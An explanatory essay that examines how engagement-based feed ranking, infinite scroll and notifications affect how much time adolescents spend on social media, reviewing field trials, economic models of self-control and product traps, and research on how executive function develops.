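In an example with invented numbers, a feed's ranking system predicts that a girl will watch video A for 30 seconds, with a 0.10 chance of liking it, and video B for 45 seconds, with a 0.04 chance of liking it. If the company awards 1 point per second and 50 points per like, A scores 30 + 5 = 35 and B scores 45 + 2 = 47. The feed shows B first, although she is less than half as likely to like it.

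The ranking depends on the company's weights as well as on the girl's predicted behaviour. If the company awarded more than 250 points per like, A would rank first with the same predictions.

Now suppose the company also asks some users whether they regret watching particular videos, and trains the system to predict their answers. The system predicts a 0.05 chance of regret for A and 0.40 for B, and the company subtracts 40 times that chance from each video's score. A's score falls by 2 points to 33 and B's falls by 16 to 31, so A now ranks first. Any multiplier above about 34 would have reversed the order.

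By showing A instead of B, the company gives up 15 expected seconds of viewing. The prediction of regret is also likely to be less accurate than the prediction of watch time, because the system logs a watch time for every video, while few people answer surveys. But a feed does not have to reward whatever holds attention longest, because the company decides what to predict and how much each prediction counts.

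### How the loop can learn a user's weak moments

Time of day is one of the inputs to the prediction, so a feed can learn to favour whatever holds a tired 13-year-old girl's attention. Suppose she watches each prank video for 8 seconds at five in the afternoon and 25 seconds at eleven at night. If the feed gives a video 1 point per second of predicted viewing, then after enough evenings a prank video will score 17 points higher at bedtime than in the afternoon.

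The system can do this without a concept of weakness or age. It would do the same if eleven o'clock were her only free hour and she had been looking forward to prank videos since lunch.

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, a seven-day audit of TikTok, shows that a pattern of behaviour is enough to fill a feed with videos about mental health, even with no distressed teenager using the account. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran test accounts that responded to such videos in different ways. The feed of the account type that engaged with the videos became saturated with them. Accounts that avoided the videos or watched passively saw fewer after the first day, but still saw some.

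Luo and colleagues studied a campaign that the Chinese platform ran for about a week in 2022. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, it slightly raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this treatment group with 100,000 from the control group.

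The reminders backfired. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think that the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect that those users liked them. In their account, the reminders prompted people to watch such videos, the system updated its estimate of their tastes, and their later feeds suited them better. In support of this, they found that the treatment group's feeds shifted towards celebrities, games, anime and sport, and that people watched a larger share of what the system offered them. Live broadcasts, which the experiment did not alter, gained no viewers.

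This explanation may well be right about the direction of the effect, but the size is harder to explain. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2% of the control group, so the figures imply that one clip of under thirty seconds nearly doubled late-night use among the people it reached. Yet the mix of videos hardly changed, with celebrity entertainment rising from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.06% during the campaign week. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system also got better at picking individual videos within each category, but they can't fully rule out that the celebrities simply made people fonder of the app.

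Whatever the mechanism, the platform ran a public campaign for sleep and got more use in the small hours. The trial doesn't show whether people wanted those extra minutes. It also doesn't measure how much use ranking causes overall, because both groups had a ranked feed throughout.

### Scrolling, autoplay and notifications

Ranking determines which video comes next, while other parts of the app determine whether another video appears without a user asking for it and whether they open the app at all.

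Chen and colleagues catalogued these features by registering as teenagers in the European Union on 17 very large platforms, including social media and online shops. They recorded 583 instances of 63 designs that prolong engagement, and social media platforms used twice as many as the others. They sorted the designs by strategy. Some pressure users by creating obligations, often social ones. Some entice them with pleasure, curiosity or rewards. Others lull them into continuing without thinking, or trap them by making it harder to leave.

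An earlier review that Chen and colleagues draw on lists infinite scroll, never-ending autoplay and notifications that prompt users to return as separate patterns from "guilty pleasure" recommendations. The European Commission draws a similar distinction in its preliminary findings against TikTok, according to ContentGrip's *EU targets TikTok’s infinite scroll, autoplay, and push alerts*.

A company can use ranking, endless scrolling, autoplay or notifications without the others. Friends' posts in date order can scroll endlessly. A ranked feed could stop after twenty videos and ask a user whether she wants more. The platform that Luo and colleagues studied already delivers videos in batches of 10 to 20, so it could ask between batches. Autoplay can start the next video however well or badly it was chosen. A notification can prompt her to open the app before she has seen any of the feed.

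Ranking, endless scrolling and notifications probably strengthen each other, since people are more likely to keep scrolling when the videos interest them. This makes trials of ranking harder to interpret. A trial that replaces the ranked feed with a chronological one usually leaves the scrolling and notifications unchanged. Even if it finds a small effect, the app as a whole may still have a strong effect on how long people use it.

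Chen and colleagues played the role of teenagers themselves, partly to avoid exposing real teenagers to hours of manipulative design. Their study therefore shows what a teenager would encounter, but not how much longer she would stay because of it.

### What changes when the user is a minor

The public knows rather little about how feeds use a child's age. The eSafety Commissioner lists age among the profile data that recommenders can use. A company could use it to keep certain videos away from a 13-year-old, or to predict her watch time more accurately, which would make the feed harder for her to leave.

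The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, as the research institute KInIT explains. The ban does not cover how the videos are ordered. The same law led TikTok to announce a feed without personalisation for its European users, according to the trade publication Tubefilter (2023). Users have to choose this feed, so a 14-year-old who never opens the settings keeps the personalised one.

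The University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* draws on interviews with 27 British adolescents aged 14 to 19, who shared their own TikTok and Instagram recommendations. The researchers argue that policy has concentrated on access and screen time and neglected the repeated exposure that recommenders create. A study like this can show what teenagers see and how they feel about it, but not whether the ranking score gives a minor's watch time the same weight as an adult's. Outsiders would most like to know this, but only the companies can disclose it.

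### Switching the ranking off

The most direct way to measure how much use ranking causes is to remove it. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) assigned consenting adult Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election campaign. Over three months, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms than those who kept the default ranking.

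Ranking raised use, at least in that setting and at that time, but some of the Instagram users appear to have moved to TikTok and YouTube. If the girl closes a dull Instagram feed at a quarter past ten and opens TikTok instead, her Instagram use falls by fifty minutes but she gains no free time. Measuring time on a single app will therefore tend to overstate the free time she gains when that app's ranking changes.

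The newest-first feed also contained more political material and more material from untrustworthy sources. People may therefore have left because there was less that they wanted to see, which has little to do with self-control. The comparison is also becoming outdated, because feeds now contain more recommended videos from strangers and fewer posts from friends. Putting followed accounts in date order would change a feed more today than it did in 2020.

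*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and the trial could measure the effect of switching in either direction. The researchers recruited American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

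Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). At the end, 82% of those who switched said they used X no less than before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the other way lowered engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero.

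Gauthier and colleagues find that a ranked feed's political effects can last after someone turns it off, because people kept following the activist accounts that the ranking had introduced them to. The evidence that it also leaves a habit of engagement is weaker. The estimated effects of turning the ranking on and off are imprecise enough that the true effects could be the same size. The groups also differed from the start, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who reject a default may respond to it differently from people who accept it. The study measured engagement from survey answers rather than logged minutes. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being.

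### Changing the ranking instead of removing it

A chronological feed is a crude alternative, and a company that wanted to treat its users better would be more likely to rank posts by something other than engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternatives on 9,386 American adults in a six-month trial around the 2024 presidential election, using a browser extension that altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. One alternative moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another did the same but also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added or substituted posts, such as news from a balanced set of outlets.

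Taken together, the replacements cut active time on Facebook by about 22 seconds (0.37 minutes) a day. They cut time on Reddit by 12 seconds and raised time on X by 19 seconds. The rise on X suggests that the company's own ranking did not maximise time spent there, and that changing a platform's ranking does not always reduce use.

These changes are very small, given how much the researchers altered. The two replacements that only reordered posts moved the average post by about 30% of the length of the list. A company could evidently change what its feed prioritises without losing much business. This also suggests that a better ranking might not lead users to go to bed earlier.

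It would be wrong, however, to treat 22 seconds as the amount of use that ranking causes.

The replacements worked mostly on posts that each platform's system had already picked, and none was designed to reduce use. The extension also ran only on desktop computers, while most people do most of their scrolling on phones.

Stray and colleagues also measured well-being with the WHO-5, a short questionnaire about mood and energy, and found no effect. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The decline came mainly from the replacements that inserted news or posts challenging political stereotypes, perhaps because the added material displaced content people valued.

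A related trial gives a stronger reason not to assume that a more civil feed is healthier. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid rude and disrespectful posts from randomly chosen desktop users for six weeks, in a sample of 664. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD, while hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect. They also became lonelier, and the researchers suspect that they had lost touch with what people around them were arguing about. The result is surprising and needs replication, but it shows that changing a feed's content can affect mental health even when access stays the same.

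### Trials on short-video apps

Political posts on a desktop computer differ greatly from what a 13-year-old watches in bed. Trials on TikTok and Douyin, its Chinese counterpart, are closer to that kind of use.

In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent one week with their normal feed and the next with a less personalised one. Screenshots from their phones showed that they opened the app less often and spent less time on it in the second week. They also reported better self-regulation and less enjoyment of TikTok. Because everyone had the normal week first, part of the difference could be due to something else that changed between the weeks, including the novelty of being in a study.

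*What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a larger two-week trial with 612 users in the EU. Turning off personalisation reduced problematic use (use that people struggle to control) but had no measurable effect on mental health.

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment in which some Douyin users were paid to turn personalisation off for four weeks and others to stop using the app for the same period. Afterwards, the first group used Douyin less than a control group did, liked it less, and reported working or studying more efficiently. The second group returned to its old level of use and reported somewhat worse mental health. Turning personalisation off therefore appears to have weakened the habit more than giving up the app for a month did.

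These results fit the critics' account better than any results from Facebook or X. When the feed was less personal, people used it less and felt more in control. But enjoyment also fell in the smallest trial, which weakens the critics' case because it suggests that people had liked some of the time they no longer spent on the feed. Personalisation may both keep people watching for longer than they intended and find them better videos, and a fall in total time would combine the two effects.

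The evidence on how use builds up is weaker. Among the 347 people who donated their TikTok histories, average daily time rose from about 29 minutes on the first day to 50 minutes after 120 days, according to UW News (2024), the University of Washington's news service. This pattern would result from a feed getting better at predicting what they would watch, from habit, or from friends starting to send them videos.

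### From adults to children

Guess and colleagues studied adults, as did Stray and colleagues. Luo and colleagues used data on users' ages to check that their two groups were alike, but their main results don't separate teenagers from everyone else. So the evidence that ranking raises use is reasonably good for adults, but we can only infer that it applies to children.

The effect could be larger for children than for adults. If a 13-year-old finds it harder than her father does to stop watching videos she likes, better-chosen videos should increase her viewing time more than his. But the effect could also be smaller, because school, homework and parents limit her time however the feed is ranked.

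According to Luo and colleagues' summary of earlier trials, leaving Facebook or switching to a chronological feed reduced use and engagement by roughly 20% to 50%. As a rough estimate, if ranking accounts for a fifth of children's use, it would account for about 7 of the 34 minutes a day that Ofcom found British 13- and 14-year-olds on TikTok spend there. The heaviest quarter of 8- to 14-year-olds spend nearly four hours a day on social media and video services, so a fifth of their use would be about 47 minutes. Nobody knows whether the same fraction applies to both groups, and that matters much more than the average does.

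A trial could measure how much use the ranking causes by giving a random half of consenting teenagers, with their parents' agreement, a feed that ranks by something other than engagement, and measuring their time across all their apps. Platforms could run such a trial more easily than anyone else. The platform that Luo and colleagues studied assigned a tenth of its registered users to an experiment about bedtime.

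## When people watch more than they want to

A trial that changed the ranking on children's feeds would show how much time the ranking adds, but not whether the children wanted to spend that time. Economists separate wanted from unwanted use by modelling how people can choose something they would have rejected in advance, and by running experiments that let people restrict their own future use.

### Present bias

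Suppose that another half hour of videos would give a 13-year-old girl 10 points of pleasure tonight and take away 14 points tomorrow, when she will be tired at school. At breakfast, when both are still ahead of her, she judges that the half hour isn't worth it. At half past ten at night, the pleasure is immediate and the tiredness is still a day away. If she now gives tomorrow's tiredness only 0.6 of its full weight, the 14 points feel like 8.4, which is less than the 10 points of pleasure, so she keeps watching.

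Economists call this present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever is immediate, beyond ordinary discounting of the future. Someone who always cared little about tomorrow would watch just as late, but she would have planned to do so at breakfast, so she would have no self-control problem.

The girl's father faces the same pleasure and the same cost, but he gives tomorrow a weight of 0.9. The cost feels like 12.6 points to him, which is more than 10, so he stops. Then the company improves its ranking, and the half hour gives 13 points of pleasure. He keeps watching too, because 13 is more than 12.6, although he loses a point by the standard he holds in the morning.

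The same improvement helps the girl, who was going to watch anyway, by reducing her loss from 4 points to 1. Here better ranking hurts only the person with stronger self-control. If a half hour of the feed had started out worth only 8 points, both of them would have stopped, and an improvement to 10 would have kept only the girl watching. So present bias alone doesn't imply that better ranking does most harm to those with the least self-control. The harm falls on whoever keeps watching because of the improvement, and a half hour worth 15 points wouldn't harm either of these two.

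### Two decision systems

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Their model shows how a well-meaning company can make the same mistake.

Each user in the model has an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". If a video appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to keep watching. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and in the model, its preferences count as what the user really wants.

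Four quantities determine what happens:

- p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, is the chance that system 1 carries the user on to the next video.
- q is the chance, after each video, that she still wants more.
- v is the average value to her of a video she wants.
- W is the value of whatever she would otherwise do with the time.

She begins by watching videos she wants, and on average there are 1/(1 − q) of them. Once she has had enough, she goes on for as long as system 1 carries her, which adds p/(1 − p) videos on average. This gives two formulas:

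expected videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The unwanted videos lengthen the session but reduce its benefit, so more engagement can mean less welfare. The table shows this for invented feeds where a wanted video is worth 2 points and the alternative is worth 1.

| Feed | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
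| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Most moreish she will accept | 0.90 | 0.91 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A company that records only the length of sessions can't tell the bottom two feeds apart, although the user gains 20 points from one and nothing from the other. If the company made the moreish feed any harder to leave, her expected benefit would turn negative and she would stop opening the app. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who one day announce that they are deleting their accounts.

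Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, because videos that are hard to leave may also be better. Suppose v rises with p, so that a wanted video is worth 2 + p points. Her benefit then peaks when p is about 0.68 and sessions last about 12 videos. The feed that maximises engagement has sessions of about 30 videos and again leaves her with no benefit. A company that pursued engagement on this feed would therefore help her at first and harm her only later.

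Engagement can also mislead a company when impulse plays no part. For example, a user may have to sit through a long series of tutorials because the feed never offered a short one. But if no video is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit.

The model's most important assumption is that the user can predict how her sessions tend to go, overruns included. She opens the app only if it is worth it on average, so nobody in the model can be worse off for having it, however hard it is to stop watching. A child who expects to watch for ten minutes every night, and is surprised every night, could be worse off. The model also leaves out habit and assumes that the feed doesn't adapt during a session. It shows that engagement can rise without welfare rising, but not how often this happens.

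Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could check whether people watch more than they want to by surveying them after sessions of different lengths to see whether satisfaction keeps rising, or by comparing the time they spend with the time they say they want to spend. Minimising regretted time would be a poor goal in itself, though, because it would be fully met if nobody opened the app.

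### Steering the feed

Users could also try to solve the problem themselves by refusing to watch videos they find hard to leave. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much of a burden this would be. In the model, a user's reflective system decides whether to start watching, and her impulsive system decides how long to continue. Some content is tempting and holds her for longer, while other content is worth more to her. The algorithm recommends whichever kind it predicts will bring more engagement.

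Suppose that tempting videos keep her watching for 20 minutes at a time and better ones for 10. If she skips half of the tempting ones, the company still gets an average of 10 minutes from each one it recommends, as much as it gets from the better ones. To get better recommendations later, she has to skip more than half of them, and she gives up some enjoyment each time.

Whether this is worth it depends on how far ahead she looks. In the hard case, where other users' behaviour has tilted the algorithm firmly towards tempting videos, she must look ahead by more than this number of recommendations:

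value of the better content / (value of the better content − value of the tempting content)

If the better content is worth 10 points to her and the tempting content 8, the threshold is 10/2, or 5. For a user who looks less far ahead than that, watching what the feed offers is the best choice by her own short-sighted standard, and the feed keeps offering the same content. Her impatience therefore keeps her up late and also affects what she sees the next evening.

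A slightly annoying button for signalling lack of interest would help. If pressing it lost her 1 point, the threshold in this example would fall from 5 to 3.5. TikTok's "Not Interested" button is roughly such a signal, when it works. Shirali's results are theorems and don't come from data on real users. They also assume that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, which a 13-year-old may not.

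### How much use is unwanted

The best measurement of unwanted use comes from an experiment on adults. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 for *Digital Addiction* and followed them from spring to July 2020. An app on their Android phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day on these combined.

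The economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. With a habit, using something today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. That needn't be a mistake, since people who practise the piano also come to play more. To measure habit formation and self-control problems separately, they randomly assigned two treatments independently of each other.

To test for habit, the researchers paid a quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the other participants, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. The lasting difference is evidence of habit, because the group was no longer being paid to use the apps less.

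To test self-control, the researchers gave 60% of the participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. They did not pay anyone to set limits. Someone who expects to choose well tomorrow has no reason to restrict herself today, so people who want limits presumably expect to choose badly. At some point 89% of this group set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. Access to the tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

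Allcott and colleagues' best-known estimate is larger. It attributes 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. They reason that unwanted use today strengthens the habit and leads to more use tomorrow, and that this effect builds up over a longer period than the experiment covered. This is plausible, but more than half of the 48 minutes comes from an economic model, which assumes, for example, that habits fade at a constant rate. The researchers made some cautious choices, such as treating the limits as a complete cure for self-control problems, and most of the alternatives they tried gave larger estimates. Readers might treat 22 minutes as roughly what the researchers observed and 48 as a reasonable extrapolation.

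Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The brief also puts the loss from this unwanted time at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. At 48 minutes a day, that is nearly 17 hours, so the loss is less than 30 cents an hour. If that is right, most of this time was only slightly worse than whatever people would have done instead. Allcott and colleagues also point out that people can overuse an app and still gain from having it.

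None of these figures measures the effect of ranking. The experiment didn't change any feeds, and the 48 minutes include web browsing and messages to friends. TikTok was not among the apps studied, and short videos have become much more popular since 2020. Of the 22 minutes that the limits removed, 12 went to other apps on the same phone. The participants had volunteered during a pandemic, and the researchers helped them set limits that matched their stated ideals. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had less effect without this help. However, their estimate of the effect of self-control problems grew when they reweighted the sample to resemble American adults.

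The main limitation for drawing conclusions about children is the age of the participants, who were 34 on average. The results were similar for those under 30, but Allcott and colleagues write that their data "cannot speak directly to those under 18". They suspect that the problem may be larger among the young, who may form habits more easily and be less aware of their own lapses. They also think that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and so may show little demand for limits.

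That would make the same experiment hard to interpret with 13-year-olds. If only 20% of them set a limit, the other 80% might be watching as much as they want, might not have noticed that they overrun, or might expect a parent to do the limiting. Researchers could improve the design by also asking them each afternoon how long they mean to watch that evening and comparing their answers with the phone's records.

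### Can we believe people who say they want to use it less?

In the experiment's baseline survey, 42% of participants said they used their smartphones the right amount and almost nobody said too little. The rest said they used them too much, and on average wanted to cut their use by 34%. There are several reasons to be cautious about counting that 34% as unwanted use.

People who say they want to use their phones less may be saying what sounds respectable. Few adults would tell a researcher that they should scroll more and read less, and a teenager who has heard for years that her phone is bad for her may repeat it. The wish may also be vague, like wanting to learn Italian without being willing to give up anything for it.

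Asking the question can even create the wish. Brown notes that people form some preferences only when someone asks about them, as when a colleague asks a lawyer whether she always saw herself in law and she realises she would rather paint. A wish formed this way can be sincere, but it is poor evidence that the lawyer was acting against her own wishes before she was asked.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to stop participants' wish to look good from affecting the results. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts, and asked them to put together a news feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. The participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-maximising feed did, and found that feed more satisfying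 than the engagement-maximising one.

This removes some of the pressure to look good, but it may introduce another bias, since people often recommend a healthier diet to others than they would enjoy themselves. The study also can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one.

Choices that cost people money are better evidence than survey answers. Participants in *Digital Addiction* gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limit tool for three weeks, and 58% gave up at least something. When they weighed a bonus for cutting their use against a fixed payment, 24% said they wanted the incentive even though it might earn them less. Some may still have been trying to please the researchers, but that doesn't easily explain why they kept their limits for weeks after the last survey, or why those who valued the limits most also tended to report more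 signs of addiction.

The limits participants set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but their use fell by only 22, mainly because the tool let most of them "snooze" a limit and carry on. Each snooze could be another failure of self-control, or a sensible change of plan when a friend sent something interesting. Some people had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes before a snooze took effect, while others could carry on at once. If temptation fades quickly, as Allcott and colleagues suggest, a person who still wants to carry on after the wait is probably making a considered choice.

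Participants also predicted their own future use, with a small reward for accuracy, and underestimated it by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. That error is small compared with their 48 minutes of unwanted use, which suggests that these adults expected most of their overuse, much like the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Whether children forecast as well matters a great deal, because someone who doesn't expect overuse won't take precautions against it.

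Allcott and colleagues propose asking whether people would choose to have an app, or one of its features, if they decided in advance. Watch time rises both with features that make people want to leave more time for an app tomorrow and with features that make them want to lock themselves out of it.

### Staying because others stay

People might also wish for less social media without having trouble with self-control. A student may dislike TikTok but keep it because everyone she knows talks about what is on it. Quitting alone would leave her out, so using the app is her best choice, and she would make the same choice if she decided in advance.

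In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist. They tested for it in 2023 with American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. To give the students a reason to answer honestly, they told them that some might have to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, on terms that depended on their answers.

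The researchers asked for three valuations:

1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account while everyone else stays on? The averages were $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.
2. How much would you need if the other participating students at your university had also been asked to deactivate for money? The averages fell to $39 and $37.
3. What would you pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students to deactivate, yourself included? On average users would pay $24 to be rid of TikTok and $6 to be rid of Instagram. Some 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform's existence.

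On these figures, TikTok leaves its average user $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had it. If she were the only one without it, she would be $79 worse off ($24 plus $55), so she keeps using it. Most economists would take her refusal to quit for less than $55 as proof that TikTok benefits her.

The students' explanations fit this account, at least for Instagram. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports that among users who stayed on a platform they wished did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Fewer mentioned addiction. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, which people mostly use alone, and found that students highly valued the apps' existence.

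Students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok if most of their classmates had left, which fits less well because there would be much less to miss. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy having something that others lack. Alternatively, students asked about the whole campus may start to give their opinion of what would be good for everyone. The map apps show that the question doesn't produce negative answers about every product, but students may disapprove of TikTok and not of maps.

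The exact shares are also uncertain. When the researchers asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, whereas 60% valued it negatively in the experiment. For Instagram, the direct question produced the higher figure, 57% against 46%. Only about half of users agreed to take part, and the Instagram users who declined were less likely to want the platform gone, though 39% of them still did.

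Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, concludes from this experiment and two other studies that many people use social media because other people do, and know that they would be better off if everyone used it less. One of the other studies found that people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand to give it up. Sunstein thinks this may be because they regard the time as wasted. But people also demand more to give up a coffee mug than they would pay for one, so the gap alone is weak evidence of a trap. The experiment with students is much better evidence, because it compares leaving alone with leaving together.

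A trap and a self-control problem can produce the same complaint ("I wish I weren't on this so much"), but they lead to different behaviour. A student who stays only because her friends do has no reason to limit her own use while they carry on. The adults in *Digital Addiction* did limit their own use, with no promise that anyone else would, so a trap can't explain their 22-minute reduction. Weak self-control alone can't explain why students who would pay to see a platform close for everyone demand $55 to leave it by themselves.

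Fear of missing out and weak self-control may both affect the same person. The girl may have TikTok because her class does, and still be watching at eleven because she finds it hard to stop. Fear of missing out seems to explain why she has an account better than why she watched for the last fifty minutes, unless her friends will be discussing those particular videos in the morning. Allcott and colleagues add that when weak self-control leads some people to overuse an app, it can become harder for others to stay away.

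Bursztyn and colleagues studied only students aged 18 and over, and they warn that children's preferences may differ. Some parents already act as if their children were in a trap. In the United States, more than 145,000 families have signed the Wait Until 8th pledge not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same school year have signed.

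## How self-control develops in childhood and adolescence

The best measurements of unwanted use come from adults. We can expect children to have more of it only if they are worse at stopping than adults, and that depends heavily on their age. Few people would expect a six-year-old to put down a tablet halfway through a cartoon, but it is less obvious that a 13-year-old is worse at stopping than an adult, and even less obvious for a 17-year-old.

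### What psychologists measure

Psychologists use the term executive function for several of the abilities involved in self-control. Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back an immediate response in favour of a goal. Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind while using it, and planning is the ability to work out a series of steps before taking the first one. Reward sensitivity, which is not an executive function, is how strongly a person responds to something pleasant or to the prospect of it. A 13-year-old who is still watching videos at eleven at night may have weak inhibitory control, have lost track of the time, or enjoy the videos more than an adult would.

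The flanker task measures inhibitory control. On each trial, a row of arrows appears on a screen, and the child presses a key to show which way the middle arrow points. This is easy when all the arrows point left. When the middle arrow points left and its neighbours point right, she has to hold back the response that the neighbours prompt, which takes her slightly longer. Then a new row appears. After many trials, the researcher compares her average times on the two kinds of row. Johnston, Gadzichowski and Shearin (2026), in *Navigating the adolescent digital playground*, a study of teenagers' media use, score the task like this:

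interference ratio = (time on conflicting rows − time on matching rows) / time on matching rows

A girl who averages 500 milliseconds on matching rows and 600 on conflicting ones has a ratio of 0.20. A boy who averages 700 and 770 is slower on both but has a ratio of 0.10, so by this measure he has better inhibitory control.

In the stop-signal task, a child presses a key as soon as an arrow appears, but on some trials a tone signals her not to. The later the tone sounds, the harder it is to stop. By varying the delay, researchers estimate how long she needs to cancel a response she has already begun.

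A delay-discounting task offers choices such as £10 today or £15 in a month. Someone who keeps choosing the smaller sum is impatient but not necessarily present-biased. To tell the difference, researchers can ask whether she would wait the extra month if the choice were £10 in a year or £15 in 13 months.

### When performance levels off

Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023), in *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*, combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. The datasets included 17 tests of executive function, which yielded 23 measures. Twenty of these measures improved with age, along much the same curve. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15 and slowly between 15 and 18, then settled at its adult level between 18 and 20. On average, more than 95% of the improvement in accuracy came before age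 18.

The total change was large, averaging 1.38 standard deviations (SD). Between 10 and 15, accuracy rose by about 0.14 SD a year, or 0.7 SD over five years. Even so, if scores follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of 15-year-olds would do worse than the average 10-year-old.

Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues (2017), in *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking*, found a later finish. They tested 5,105 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, and combined three measures of self-regulation:

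- The Stroop task, in which a word such as "BLUE" appears in yellow and the participant has to name the colour of the letters.
- The Tower of London, a puzzle about moving balls between rods. The researchers timed how long people thought before their first move on the hardest problems.
- A questionnaire on planning, with items such as "I often act without thinking".

The combined score rose with age and levelled off between 23 and 26. Steinberg and colleagues also measured sensation seeking, the attraction to new and exciting experiences, which peaked at 19. The table gives some of their averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

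| Age | Stroop: correct answers on conflicting words | Tower of London: seconds before first move | Self-rated planning (0–100) | Self-rated sensation seeking (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 85.7% (14.0) | 4.4 (2.7) | 69.6 (24.7) | 56.0 (27.4) |
| 12–13 | 88.3% (12.5) | 4.3 (2.7) | 69.8 (25.5) | 57.5 (28.1) |
| 14–15 | 90.7% (11.6) | 5.1 (4.4) | 68.2 (27.8) | 56.8 (30.1) |
| 16–17 | 92.2% (10.5) | 5.3 (4.4) | 69.8 (26.9) | 61.6 (27.8) |
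| 18–21 | 93.1% (10.0) | 6.2 (4.7) | 72.7 (27.2) | 62.2 (27.7) |
| 22–25 | 92.8% (10.7) | 6.2 (4.6) | 74.4 (26.4) | 60.1 (27.7) |
| 26–30 | 92.5% (10.8) | 6.5 (5.3) | 74.0 (26.0) | 56.2 (28.7) |

The two studies conflict less than their headline ages suggest. On the Stroop task, the measure most like those Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues used, scores stop rising at 18 to 21. The later age comes from the puzzle and the questionnaire. *The longitudinal development of social and executive functions in late adolescence* cites a meta-analysis that also found that planning still improves between late adolescence and early adulthood. So self-control does not mature at a single age.

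Self-regulation rose with age in nine of the 11 countries but did not clearly rise in India or Jordan. Steinberg and colleagues say they have no ready explanation for this.

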